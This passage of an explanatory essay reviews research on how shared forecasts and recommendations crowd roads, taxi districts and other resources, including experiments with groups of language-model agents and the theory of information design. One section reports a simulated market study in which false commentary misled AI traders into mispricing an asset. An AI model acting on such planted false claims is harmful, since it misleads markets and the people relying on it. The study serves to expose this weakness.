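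In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), Google researchers Arora, Li and colleagues simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that the app saved its users 6.5% of their travel time. Users whose route the app had changed saved 12.5%, which implies that it changed the route of about half of them. The figures compare users' trips with the routes they would otherwise have taken, so they don't include any delay or relief for other drivers. The traffic data came from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were quieter. Arora and colleagues expected larger savings as congestion returned, but a busier network also leaves less room for diverted cars.

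### Florence, Milan and Rome

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated morning traffic in three Italian cities and measured how navigation services affected all vehicles. They estimated the trips from GPS records and obtained routes from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. They raised the share of vehicles following a service from zero to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The remaining vehicles took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations to represent drivers' imperfect knowledge.

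As more vehicles followed a service, traffic used fewer roads. When every vehicle followed one, 12–14% fewer road segments carried traffic in Florence, 4–7% fewer in Milan and 10–14% fewer in Rome than when none did. Main roads make up about 6% of the network, but in Milan their share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 10% to 26%.

Concentration didn't always do harm. In heavy traffic in Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services reduced emissions by 19–22% even when every vehicle followed them. In Florence, the benefit was largest at 70–80% adoption. In Rome, emissions fell at first, but with four of the services they ended up higher than with no service at all:

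| Service in Rome, heavy traffic | Adoption with the lowest emissions | Increase over no adoption when adoption is high |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Maps | 20% | 9.1% |
| Mapbox | 40% | 4.6% |
| Google Maps | 40% | 2.2% |
| TomTom Fastest | 40% | 0.5% |

Cornacchia and colleagues trace the difference to where the services sent the traffic. In Milan, the services directed vehicles to several major roads that had been lightly used, while in Rome they directed them to a few that were already busy. As in the taxi example, the effect depended on how much room was available.

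These simulations probably overstate the harm from live navigation at high adoption. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the recommendations reflected typical traffic and didn't change when the simulated roads filled up. A live service would detect the congestion, though with some delay, and could send later drivers elsewhere. The results are closer to what would happen if everyone followed a fixed forecast that didn't account for their response to it.

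Emissions aren't an exact measure of lost time either. They rise in congestion, but they also depend on distance and speed.

### A field experiment with Google Maps

The best causal evidence on roads comes from an experiment in ten large US cities, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). In each city, the researchers picked about 100 congested road segments. For six months, Google Maps alternated daily between its ordinary routing and routing that steered drivers away from these segments when another route took a similar time. The change affected fewer than 2% of observed trips.

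Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments. Across all affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic, they rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at the busiest times. The researchers measured speeds on the roads themselves, so the benefit extended to drivers who didn't use the app.

The ordinary routes therefore put too much traffic on some roads, but this needn't be crowding in the strict sense, where a driver would gain by switching alone. On Pigou's two roads, for example, every trip takes 60 minutes at equilibrium. If 2% of drivers move from the narrow road to the wide one, their trips still take 60 minutes, but everyone else's take only 58.8. The drivers who move gain nothing, so they wouldn't have moved on their own. Since Google chose alternative routes with similar travel times, its result fits an inefficient equilibrium at least as well as it fits crowding.

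The experiment compared two ways of guiding drivers, so we can't use it to determine whether traffic would be faster or slower without Google Maps. The reported gains are in speed, and the saving in total travel time would be smaller if diverted drivers drove farther.

### How steeply delay rises with traffic

When a forecast sends too many drivers to one road, the loss depends on how sharply the road slows down as traffic increases. Suppose drivers choose between two identical roads, and a trip takes 60 minutes if they split evenly. The table compares the earlier linear delay, $20 + 80x$ minutes for a share $x$ of the drivers, with a steeper one, $20 + 640x^4$.

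| Division of traffic | Average trip, linear delay | Average trip, steep delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 60.0 min | 60.0 min |
| 55:45 | 60.4 min | 64.0 min |
| 60:40 | 61.6 min | 76.3 min |
| 70:30 | 66.4 min | 129.1 min |

Even a 60:40 split adds less than two minutes when delay rises linearly with traffic, because the time saved by drivers on the quieter road offsets most of the time lost by the others. The same split adds 16 minutes when delay rises steeply.

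Bangalore seems to be closer to the linear case. In *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, Kreindler (2024) found that delay there rose moderately and linearly with the density of traffic. Commuters in a study in the city drove for 1.5 hours each weekday at an average of only 14 km/h, according to a summary from the IGC, a research centre. Kreindler also ran a field experiment that charged commuters for driving at busy times, and used GPS data to see how they responded. In simulations based on these results, the best possible charges shortened trips only slightly.

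Very slow traffic can thus be close to the best that drivers could achieve by travelling at different times. The result for Bangalore limits how much drivers can lose from an inefficient equilibrium in departure times. It doesn't directly limit how much they can lose from a forecast that pushes them away from equilibrium, but the linear relationship suggests that a moderate error would do fairly little harm. However, Kreindler's simulations concern when people travel, and a single junction or bridge may slow down much more sharply than the city does on average.

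New York appears to be different. In January 2025, the city began charging most cars $9 to enter the central business district. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared speeds there with those in a weighted combination of other large US cities. This observational study found that the toll raised speeds in the district by 11%.

Trips that stayed outside the district also became 0.4% to 1.9% faster, and there was little sign that diverted traffic had slowed other roads. Cook and colleagues attribute the size of these effects to steep congestion functions, meaning that removing a few cars raises speeds a lot. Adding a few cars should then slow traffic considerably. On such roads, a forecast that sends drivers to the wrong place would do serious harm, but one that spreads them out would help more than it would in Bangalore.

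### How to isolate the effect of a forecast

None of these field studies isolates crowding caused by a forecast. In Yokohama and Singapore, too few drivers had the forecast to crowd one another. The Uber outage affected enough drivers, but Lu and colleagues didn't measure the total effect on the service. The cafeteria trial measured the accuracy of the forecasts but not how long people waited.

A better test would record the outcome for everyone while varying the share of people who see the forecast. The earlier example of 100 taxis illustrates what a company could learn from this. District A has 60 riders, district B has 40, and drivers without the forecast split evenly between the two.

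| Drivers who follow the forecast | Pickups by all drivers | Chance of a fare with the forecast | Chance of a fare without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | – | 90% |
| 10% | 95 | 100% | 94% |
| 30% | 95 | 92% | 96% |
| 60% | 80 | 75% | 88% |
| All | 60 | 60% | – |

When 10% of drivers follow the forecast, they do better than other drivers, and when 30% follow it, they do worse, but the fleet makes 95 pickups in both cases. A company that compared only the two groups would abandon the forecast at 30%, although it still helps. The fall in followers' chances shows that district A has become crowded, but to find out whether the forecast does harm, the company has to compare total pickups with the total on days when nobody sees a forecast.

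The company should therefore assign whole cities or periods at random to different shares, since drivers in the same city affect one another's results. Periods of several weeks would be better than alternate days, because drivers remember yesterday's crowd and need time to learn how far to trust the forecast. The rules for fares and bonuses should stay the same throughout. The company should also count riders who gave up, because a fleet's drivers can stay busy while one district goes without taxis.

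Hospitals that publish emergency-room waits could run the same test, as could operators of car parks and charging stations. They would need to compare the average wait across all sites, including for people who never looked at the figures, because a shorter queue at one site may only mean that people queued at another.

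## Experiments with groups of AI agents

An experimenter can give every AI agent in a group the same message, then change one sentence of it and run the group again from the same starting position, which a taxi company could not do with its drivers. The agents in these experiments are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Copies of one model are far more alike than any crowd of people, so if similarity causes crowding, it should appear in these experiments.

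### Fifty agents and two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, choose between two identical roads. A trip took $20 + 80x$ minutes on a road used by a share $x$ of the agents, so every trip took 60 minutes when the agents split evenly. The experimenters assigned the roads at random on the first day, and the agents chose for themselves on the next 59 days.

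The agents had no memory between days. Each morning, a new prompt explained the game, listed the roads the agent had taken and its travel times for the past five days, and asked it to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The prompt also included one of four messages. One said there was no report, one gave yesterday's times on both roads, and one was a tip naming the road that had been less crowded. The last added a warning to the tip that "many drivers are expected to see this same information and switch", so the road might become congested.

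| Daily message | Average trip | Agents changing roads each day | Agents taking yesterday's emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 min | 99% | 96% |
| Yesterday's times | 71 min | 66% | 69% |
| Tip | 64 min | 71% | 54% |
| Tip and warning | 95 min | 7% | 4% |

These figures summarise ten runs of each version, leaving out the first five days. If the agents had chosen by tossing coins, their trips would have averaged 60.8 minutes.

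Without a report, the agents switched back and forth between the roads together, as the four drivers did. In one run, 29 agents took the slower road and 21 took the other. The next day, all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, so the split became 2 to 48. Experience alone was enough to align the agents, because everyone on the slower road had the same slow trip and responded in the same way.

Reporting yesterday's travel times reduced these swings. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated simple learners, which estimate each road's travel time and usually pick the one they think is faster. The same report had the opposite effect on these learners. Their average trip rose from 61 minutes to 91, because the report gave learners with different experiences the same figures to act on. As in the taxi example, the effect of a report depends on what would have happened without it.

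### Why the warning kept a road empty

With the warning, about 48 of the 50 agents took the same road day after day. They responded like the taxi drivers who reason two steps ahead, a strategy that fails when nearly everyone uses it.

The warning of a rush to the emptier road was a self-defeating forecast, because it led the agents to stay away. The road was still empty the next morning, so the message named it again and repeated the warning.

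The result is far from a Nash equilibrium. When 47 agents are on one road and three on the other, a trip on the busy road takes 95.2 minutes. Unlike the drivers on Pigou's two roads, an agent on the busy road could save time by switching alone, which would cut its trip to 26.4 minutes.

In groups of 20, agents that had a fast trip on the empty road always returned to the crowded one the next day, while those that had a slow trip switched roads only 3% of the time. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to day 100, and the crowding persisted in all of them.

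The agents gave a one-sentence reason for every choice. In one run with the warning, 89% of the reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. This fits the explanation above, but a model's stated reason may not describe how it reached its answer.

Replacing the warning with the previous day's travel times on day 31 ended the pattern, but not immediately. That day, at least 96% of the agents took the road that had been almost empty, and trips still took 94 minutes or more. From day 36 to day 50, trips averaged between 67 and 74 minutes. In the reverse experiment, no agent took the recommended road on the first day of the warning.

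Figures could also weaken the warning when agents received both. Adding the previous day's travel times to the tip and warning drew more agents to the emptier road, which too few had been taking, and cut the average trip from 95 minutes to 86. Adding them to the tip alone raised the share of agents taking that road from 54% to 82%, which was too many, and the average trip rose from 64 minutes to 80.

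The wording also affected travel times. A stronger warning produced trips of almost 100 minutes. One paraphrase worked like the original, but another gave an average of 83 minutes, with a quarter of the agents changing roads each day. In groups of 20, including past tips in each agent's record raised the average to nearly 100 minutes, even though it might have helped agents see that the recommended road always stayed empty.

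### Other models and more reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the last two versions with other models, and with settings that let a model work through a problem before answering. Each average below comes from five runs.

| Model | Reasoning | Tip | Tip and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | None | 65.2 min | 94.0 min |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Low | 66.9 min | 70.0 min |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Medium | 62.3 min | 74.7 min |
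| GPT-6 Luna | None | 67.8 min | 78.4 min |
| GPT-6 Luna | Medium | 92.4 min | 89.5 min |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No setting | 85.3 min | 88.0 min |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | None | 78.1 min | 83.3 min |

The warning made agents avoid the emptier road, which the tip recommended, in every case except GPT-6 Luna with medium reasoning. Reasoning led those agents to avoid the road after the tip alone, and adding the warning made no consistent difference. Reasoning helped another model resist the warning.

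The small increases for Claude and Gemini hide a larger change. If a share $f$ of the agents takes the road that was emptier the day before, then over many days

$$\text{average trip} = 60 + 160\left[\left(\bar f - \tfrac12\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f)\right],$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of $f$. The first term is the cost of a lasting lean towards one response, and the second is the cost of variation from day to day. For Claude, the warning lowered $\bar f$ from 26% to 13%, which added 12.5 minutes through the first term. But the agents' behaviour also became steadier, which saved 9.8 minutes through the second.

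### Warning only some of the agents

In groups of 20 agents, Ezaki and colleagues gave some agents the tip and warning and the rest yesterday's times. The warning helped somewhat when only a minority received it.

| Agents warned | Average trip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 min |
| 5 | 65 min |
| 10 | 69 min |
| 15 | 80 min |
| 20 | 95 min |

About 70% of agents who see yesterday's times take the emptier road, which is too many, while only 4% of warned agents take it. If 30% of the group is warned and nobody else changes their behaviour, the overall share is

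$$0.7 \times 70\% + 0.3 \times 4\% \approx 50\%.$$

This calculation predicts the best share to warn fairly well, but it underestimates how uneven the split still is from day to day. Trips were shortest, averaging 63.5 minutes, when 12 of the 50 agents were warned, but giving everyone the plain tip worked almost as well. The benefit also depends on knowing how each message affects a particular model. Nearly all agents running GPT-6 Luna on medium reasoning avoided the named road after either message, so mixing the tip and the warning could hardly have balanced the roads.

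### The same roads with people

Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people online to play the game in 12 groups of 20, for 40 days. Six groups saw the previous day's times, and six saw the tip and warning. Their trips averaged 62.0 and 61.8 minutes, respectively, about what they would have averaged if all 20 people had tossed coins. With the same messages, trips in groups of 20 AI agents took 73 and 96 minutes.

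The people did well as a group because they behaved differently from one another. Some consistently took the emptier road and others consistently avoided it, much like the direct and contrary responders in Selten and colleagues' experiment. On average, 51% of them took the emptier road with either message. Of the 100 warned agents examined individually, 98 took the emptier road less than 10% of the time.

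Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents. Everyone saw the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many. The first and last rows come from the earlier groups.

| AI agents among 20 players | All players | People | AI agents | People taking the emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 min | 61.8 min | – | 51% |
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 65% |
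| 10 | 61.9 min | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 83% |
| 15 | 71.0 min | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 91% |
| 20 | 96 min | – | 96 min | – |

As the number of agents grew, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. This kept the roads almost balanced with up to ten agents, but with 15 there were too few people to balance them. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes, the people need 40 and the average is 70. The actual average of 71 was therefore close to the best the people could achieve.

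People seem to have adapted to the results rather than to an accurate idea of whom they were playing. When asked afterwards, they estimated the share of AI agents at 63% on average in groups where it was 25%, and at 69% in groups where it was 75%.

If the agents had chosen routes for real passengers, those passengers would have spent nearly twice as long on the road as people who chose for themselves. The average for the whole group does not show this difference.

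### Limits of the road experiment

The agents' prompt included an instruction to consider how other drivers might react, which the instructions for people lacked. This could explain part of the difference between agents and people, because it encouraged the kind of second-guessing that kept the road empty. The agents did well with the plain tip, so the instruction alone didn't keep GPT-5.4 mini on one road, but it may have strengthened the warning's effect. People also earned a bonus for short trips, and they played the game at a different time from the all-agent groups.

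The evidence from the mixed groups is weaker than the regular pattern in the table suggests. The researchers organised the 24 groups into eight sets, each with one group of every composition. In all eight sets, the split between the roads became more uneven as agents were added. The probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 256 if the sets were independent, but some sets shared recruitment sessions. Treating the sets that were planned to share a session as one unit raises the probability to 1 in 16. The groups that needed the most people also filled first, so their members may have differed from those who joined later.

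The main limitation is that Ezaki and colleagues never mixed different models in one group. They attribute the crowding to copies of one model interpreting a shared message the same way. Mixing models within a group would test that claim more directly.

### Copies that need to differ

A simpler experiment does compare copies of the same model with different models. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, or for giving a different one.

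| Pair | Same answer, no reward for matching or differing | Same answer, reward for matching | Same answer, reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Pairing different models removed most of the disadvantage.

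The models' written reasoning usually contained the right idea. When the models had to make different choices, most of the relevant sentences were about choosing something obscure, but this strategy fails when both copies think of the same obscure thing. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy lowered the rate of agreement by only two percentage points.

The models' answers differed more when Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Two copies of the same model then gave the same answer 12% of the time, and two different models did so 3% of the time. The models knew plenty of answers but had not randomised well among them on their own. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also helped, but people's answers still differed more than the models' did at the maximum setting.

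The models averaged 27%, but ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3, which gave almost the same answers every time. All ten reasoning models agreed with their copies less often than any of the six others. The experiment used models available in November 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

These were one-off choices between pairs. Agents in a repeated game also see past results, which could help them spread out.

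### When a better model stops being an advantage

Chong and colleagues ran a small pilot with real models to test their minority game formula, which predicts the share of players at which a better model loses its advantage. Eleven agents saw the last three winning sides, along with their own recent choices and scores. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same family.

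| Pro players | Pro players' win rate | Flash-Lite players' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 37% |
| 1 | 43.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 37% | 38% |
| 3 | 36.5% | 38% |
| 6 | 27% | 43.5% |
| 11 | 30% | – |

If all the players had tossed coins, about 38% would have won. A single Pro player did better than the others, two or three did about as well, and six did much worse. A group of only Pro players also did worse than a group of only Flash-Lite players.

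The pilot gave estimates of 0.039 for $\epsilon$, the ordinary players' lean towards one side, and 0.737 for $q$, the better model's probability of choosing the other side. From these, the formula predicts that the advantage disappears at a share of 14%, and the measured share was 13%. The match is partly luck, because the data are so limited that the prediction could easily have been anywhere from 7% to 25%.

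Each row is based on two or three runs of 100 rounds, and the single Pro player's advantage could be due to chance. The loss for six Pro players is clearer, but it doesn't show that they could predict the other players' choices. Six out of 11 is a majority, so if all six follow the same rule, they lose whichever side they choose.

To test whether similar choices caused the loss, Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number between 0 and 1, to use or ignore. An agent could have made its choice independent of the others' by choosing side A whenever its number was below one half. The correlation between Pro players' choices fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but it barely changed when there were three. The Pro players didn't regain their advantage in these groups, and a Pro player that was the only one in its group lost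 the advantage it had had before.

Few agents seem to have used the number to randomize their choices. Pro players' choices matched the obvious rule 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The test therefore shows that an agent with access to randomness may not use it, but gives little evidence about what would happen if it did.

In theory, randomising works only if players do more of it as the better model spreads. Take the earlier example of 1,000 players, where the ordinary players choose side B 60% of the time and users of the better model choose A 80% of the time. With 400 users, A becomes the crowded side. If the users replaced half of their choices with coin tosses, they would choose A 65% of the time, and the sides would be level:

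$$400 \times 0.65 + 600 \times 0.4 = 500.$$

If the users tossed a coin slightly more often, A would become the winning side again. A group of 800 users would have to toss a coin for about 92% of their choices, and the better model would then be of little use to them.

### Capacity and overload

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) simulated seven devices competing for a fixed number of places, from one to six, such as charging slots. More sophisticated versions of the system overloaded more often than simpler ones when there were places for fewer than about half of the devices, and less often when there were places for more than half.

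The language models were GPT-2 and similar models with 124 to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each model only predicted the next demand figure from a list of past ones. A separate program turned the prediction into a probability of requesting a place, using rules that made some devices follow the prediction and others act against it. In the most sophisticated version, the program also sorted the devices into "tribes" with similar tendencies.

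The simplest version used a formula for independent coin tosses instead of a language model, weighted so that average demand equalled capacity. The result under scarcity therefore shows that well-calibrated coin tosses beat this set of rules, which is a much narrower claim than the one in the title.

Counting only overloads also makes the results under abundance look better than they are, because it ignores unused capacity. With tribes, an average of three or four devices requested a place even when there was room for more. They rarely exceeded a capacity of five, but they left places empty. The weighted coin tosses would fill five places on average and overload the system 36% of the time.

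The tribes illustrate how the effect of correlated choices depends on capacity. The devices typically split into two groups of three and one device on its own, so at most a few moved together. In a larger version with 15 devices, adding tribes lowered the overload rate by 12 percentage points when there were six places and raised it by nine points when there were ten.

Mori and Johnson ran a similar game with more capable models, in groups of three or four. The larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%, but size may not explain the gap because they played under partly different conditions. If each agent had decided by a coin toss weighted to match capacity, the resource would have been overloaded in 26% of rounds with three agents and one place, and in 31% with four agents and two places.

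The comparison with coin tosses is also harsher on the agents than it looks, because they had no particular reason to prevent overloads. An agent scored a point for requesting a place when there was room and for staying away when there was an overload. In the mixed equilibrium for three such players and one place, each player tosses a fair coin, and the resource is overloaded half the time. With four players and two places, it is overloaded 57% of the time. The smaller models' overload rate was therefore close to what rational, self-interested players would produce, but the larger models' rate was well above it.

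### A false report in a simulated market

Agreement between agents can also help. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), language models traded a single asset in a simulated market. The models could see an estimate of the asset's true value, and they all bought when the price was too low. This moved the price towards the true value, so the more AI traders there were, the more accurate the price became.

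The researchers then told all the traders, in market commentary, that the estimate was 25–30% too high and that they should trade on a lower figure. With each of three models, pricing errors grew as the share of AI traders rose. When all the traders were AI agents, the errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42% to 68% of orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with all of them under neutral commentary.

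The traders acted on a false claim about value, so correcting the claim would have solved the problem. The agents that left the road empty knew it was less crowded, but avoided it because of what they expected others to do. Adding more copies didn't protect against either problem, because the copies' errors didn't cancel out.

Ross and colleagues also compared how seven models traded in 64 situations, leaving out the part of each response explained by the gap between price and value. The rest of the response was more similar between models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Having the same developer made no significant difference. If this is right, buying models from several companies may not make their choices independent. The comparison has only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than it appears from the reported significance levels.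 Each simulated market also contained copies of only one model, so we don't know how much mixing models would have helped.

### When agents coordinate well

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, found that how past rounds are described can determine whether identical agents reach stable play. Their agents repeatedly chose routes through a network like Braess's, with and without the shortcut, and saw the history in one of eight formats. Play was steadier and closer to equilibrium when agents saw a summary instead of the full transcript, and when they learned less about the others' choices. Telling them how much they would have gained from the best alternative, rather than only what they had earned, also helped.

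In the game with the warning, an agent on the crowded road would have learned each day that it could have saved about 69 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues came closest to giving agents this information when they added yesterday's times to the warning, and trips became nine minutes shorter. But being close to equilibrium can be bad for the group, as it is in Braess's network with the shortcut.

Mori and Johnson describe an experiment by Takata and colleagues in which 20 language-model agents could talk to one another in a version of the El Farol bar problem. The agents formed social groups, and attendance stayed slightly above the bar's capacity. This is a moderately good result, but unlike the road agents, these agents could coordinate by talking.

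With the plain tip, GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 64 minutes, which shows that identical agents can share two roads fairly well without talking. In the earlier formula for correlated choices, this average corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, and the people's average of 62 minutes to almost none. The two groups seem to have avoided a crowd in different ways. People had lasting differences in how they responded. The agents, as far as we can tell, had nearly the same tendencies, but after the tip each was about equally likely to take either road. Adding a line of accurate travel times was enough to upset this balance and raise the average to 80 minutes.

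Similarity among agents is dangerous mainly when their common response is also predictable. A message can make it predictable, as when a one-sentence tip added 29 minutes to GPT-5.4 mini's trips. The choice of model mattered about as much, since average trips after the same tip ranged from 62 to 92 minutes across models.

The evidence that more capable models crowd more is weaker. It comes mainly from Ross and colleagues' comparison of seven models and from the results for larger models in very small groups. The reasoning models that Ballestero and colleagues tested were better at acting differently from their copies. Medium reasoning also brought GPT-5.4 mini close to the human result after the tip, but GPT-6 Luna did worse with reasoning than without it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that models also differ in how well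 they do in groups playing games where selfish choices harm everyone.

A road experiment with several models in each group would help distinguish between these explanations. If different models make different choices as often as they did when naming cities and colours, the crowd should shrink. But GPT-5.4 mini, Claude and Gemini all took the emptier road less often after the warning, so a mixed group could still leave that road nearly empty.

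## Ways to share information without causing a crowd

A forecast causes a crowd only when all five premises of the crowding argument hold, so a provider can prevent the crowd by making any one of them false. Damping or averaging the figures, informing only some people and warning a minority of agents all target the fifth premise by reducing how many people respond at once. A provider can also send people different messages, have them compare different options, charge them for using crowded places or let them book in advance.

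### Private recommendations

If a provider tells each person privately where to go, it no longer points everyone to the same option, which removes the second premise. But people will follow the advice only if they can't do better by ignoring it.

In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann described the case in which they can't, now known as a correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of choices at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own part. No player can gain by disobeying as long as the others obey. If $p(s_i, s_{-i})$ is the probability that the mediator recommends $s_i$ to player $i$ and $s_{-i}$ to the others, then for every alternative $s_i'$,

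$$\sum_{s_{-i}} p(s_i, s_{-i})\,\bigl[\,C_i(s_i, s_{-i}) - C_i(s_i', s_{-i})\,\bigr] \le 0.$$

Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a review of Aumann's article, note that the name comes from Rosenthal.

In the simple case of the four drivers on two identical roads, the mediator picks two of them at random for road 1 and sends the others to road 2. Each driver knows that one other driver was sent to the same road. Obeying gives a 60-minute trip and switching gives an 80-minute one, so all four obey. The mediator must send exactly two drivers to each road, because tossing a separate coin for each driver would raise the average trip to 70 minutes.

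In a very large crowd, the incentive to follow a recommendation is weaker. If each road takes $20 + 80x$ minutes and half the drivers get each recommendation, everyone needs 60 minutes. A driver who disobeyed would also need 60 minutes, and so would neither gain nor lose by it.

Recommendations can sometimes do better than any Nash equilibrium. In one of Aumann's two-player examples, recommendations give each player 5 points on average, while the best Nash equilibrium gives each 4⅔. But *Information Design in Large Anonymous Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2021) proves that this can't happen in a very large crowd if everyone knows the conditions and costs rise with use. Every correlated equilibrium is then a mixture of Wardrop equilibria and has the same costs.

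Private recommendations can bring a crowd to equilibrium, but they can't correct a slow equilibrium that everyone understands. On Pigou's two roads, for example, a driver the app sends to the wide road always saves time by taking the narrow one instead.

### Recommendations when conditions are uncertain

A provider has more influence when drivers are uncertain about road conditions, because they also learn something about the roads from its recommendations. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris extended Aumann's idea to this case. In their Bayes correlated equilibrium, the provider knows the actual conditions, while drivers know only the odds and their own recommendation. Information design is the study of which messages a provider should send in this setting.

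Das, Kamenica and Mirka (2017), in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, give the following example, converted here to minutes. A highway takes the same time however many people use it, which is 20 minutes on half of all days and 56 minutes on the other half, when there are roadworks. A side road takes $32 + 72s$ minutes when a share $s$ of the drivers use it.

If everyone knows about the roadworks, a third of the drivers take the side road, and both roads take 56 minutes. The average trip would be shortest if only a sixth took the side road. On days with roadworks, the app therefore sends a random sixth of the drivers to the side road and the rest to the highway. On normal days, it sends everyone to the highway.

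| Information | Average trip, normal day | Average trip, roadworks | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 min | 54.5 min | 38 min |
| Full, to everyone | 20 min | 56 min | 38 min |
| Private recommendations | 20 min | 54 min | 37 min |

Drivers have a reason to follow either message. Those told to take the side road know there are roadworks, and their trip takes 44 minutes instead of 56 on the highway. For those told to take the highway, the probability of roadworks is now 5/11, so they expect the trip to take 36.4 minutes on the highway and 37.5 on the side road.

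No public message can achieve this. Whatever it says, some drivers still take the highway, and any who take the side road expect their trip to take just as long. The average trip therefore takes as long as drivers expect the highway to take, which averages 38 minutes over all days.

The gain is only one minute, although 37 minutes is the best possible average. It also depends on drivers having accurate beliefs. A driver who thought roadworks happened on 55% of days instead of 50% would expect to do better by ignoring advice to take the highway. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) studies how far drivers' beliefs can differ before recommendations stop working.

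On other networks, private recommendations may not achieve the best outcome even if everyone follows them. Das and colleagues also consider a version of Braess's network in which the delays on the narrow stretches vary. Every public message leads to the same average travel time there too, and the best private recommendations close only about 30% of the gap between that time and the lowest possible average.

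Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como (2023), in *Information design in Bayesian routing games*, found that a provider's task is easier when conditions vary more. Suppose each of two roads slows down by $a$ minutes as its share of the traffic rises from 0 to 1. One road is longer when empty, by an amount that averages $m$ minutes and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the best division always uses both roads, recommendations can achieve it when

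$$\sigma^2 \ge m\,(2a - m).$$

With $a = 80$, $\sigma$ must be at least 13 minutes if the average difference is one minute, and at least 39 minutes if it is ten. If one road is usually much better, drivers whom the app sends to the other won't believe they are better off there. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) extends the analysis to networks in which roads belong to several routes.

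### Public reports of demand

*Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2024) studies public messages for cases where drivers know the roads but not how many other people will travel.

In their example, converted to minutes and drivers, 1,000 people travel on half of all days and 500 on the others. A narrow road takes 60 minutes with 1,000 drivers on it and proportionally less with fewer. A wide road always takes 50 minutes. Without a report, everyone takes the narrow road, which takes 30 minutes on quiet days and 60 on busy ones. Two-thirds of all trips fall on busy days, so a driver expects 50 minutes on either road and has no reason to switch.

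If a public report gives the number of travellers, 167 drivers move to the wide road on busy days, and everyone's trip on those days takes 50 minutes. The average trip time across all days drops from 50 minutes to 43.

Everyone sees the same report, so the second premise still holds, and the remedy depends on drivers anticipating one another. In this example, failing to do so does little harm, because even if all 1,000 drivers took the wide road on a busy day, the trip would take only 50 minutes. If the wide road also slowed down with traffic, the same report could cause a crowd.

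Griesbach and colleagues prove that with linear delays and drivers in equilibrium, full disclosure is always the best public message if the network is series-parallel, meaning its roads are joined only side by side or end to end. On any other network, such as Braess's with the shortcut, withholding some information is better for some combination of delays and demand. They also tested real road networks, which are not series-parallel, and found that full disclosure was still very often best.

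### Recommendations and a tax in the laboratory

In *Persuade or Price?*, Lu (2025) compared private recommendations with a tax in an experiment with 170 students at Georgia State University. In each round, the computer put participants into new groups of five, and each participant chose box A or box B. Box A gave 30 points in the good state and 10 in the bad state, which were equally likely. Box B gave $30 - 5X$ points in both states, where $X$ was the number of people in the group who chose it.

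In the good state, the group does best when everyone chooses A. In the bad state, if $X$ people choose B, the group earns $50 + 20X - 5X^2$ points in total, which is highest when $X = 2$. People who don't know the state expect 20 points from A, so in equilibrium about two of them choose B in either state.

After ten rounds without any intervention, half the participants played ten rounds with a tax of 5 points on box B. The other half received private recommendations that they were free to ignore. In the good state, all five people in a group were advised to choose A. In the bad state, two people picked at random were advised to choose B and the other three to choose A. A recommendation of B therefore proved that the state was bad, while a recommendation of A meant a 62.5% chance that it was good.

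| People choosing box B | Best for the group | Before recommendations | With recommendations | Before tax | With tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | 0 | 1.90 | 1.28 | 1.85 | 1.33 |
| Bad state | 2 | 1.73 | 2.49 | 2.00 | 1.38 |

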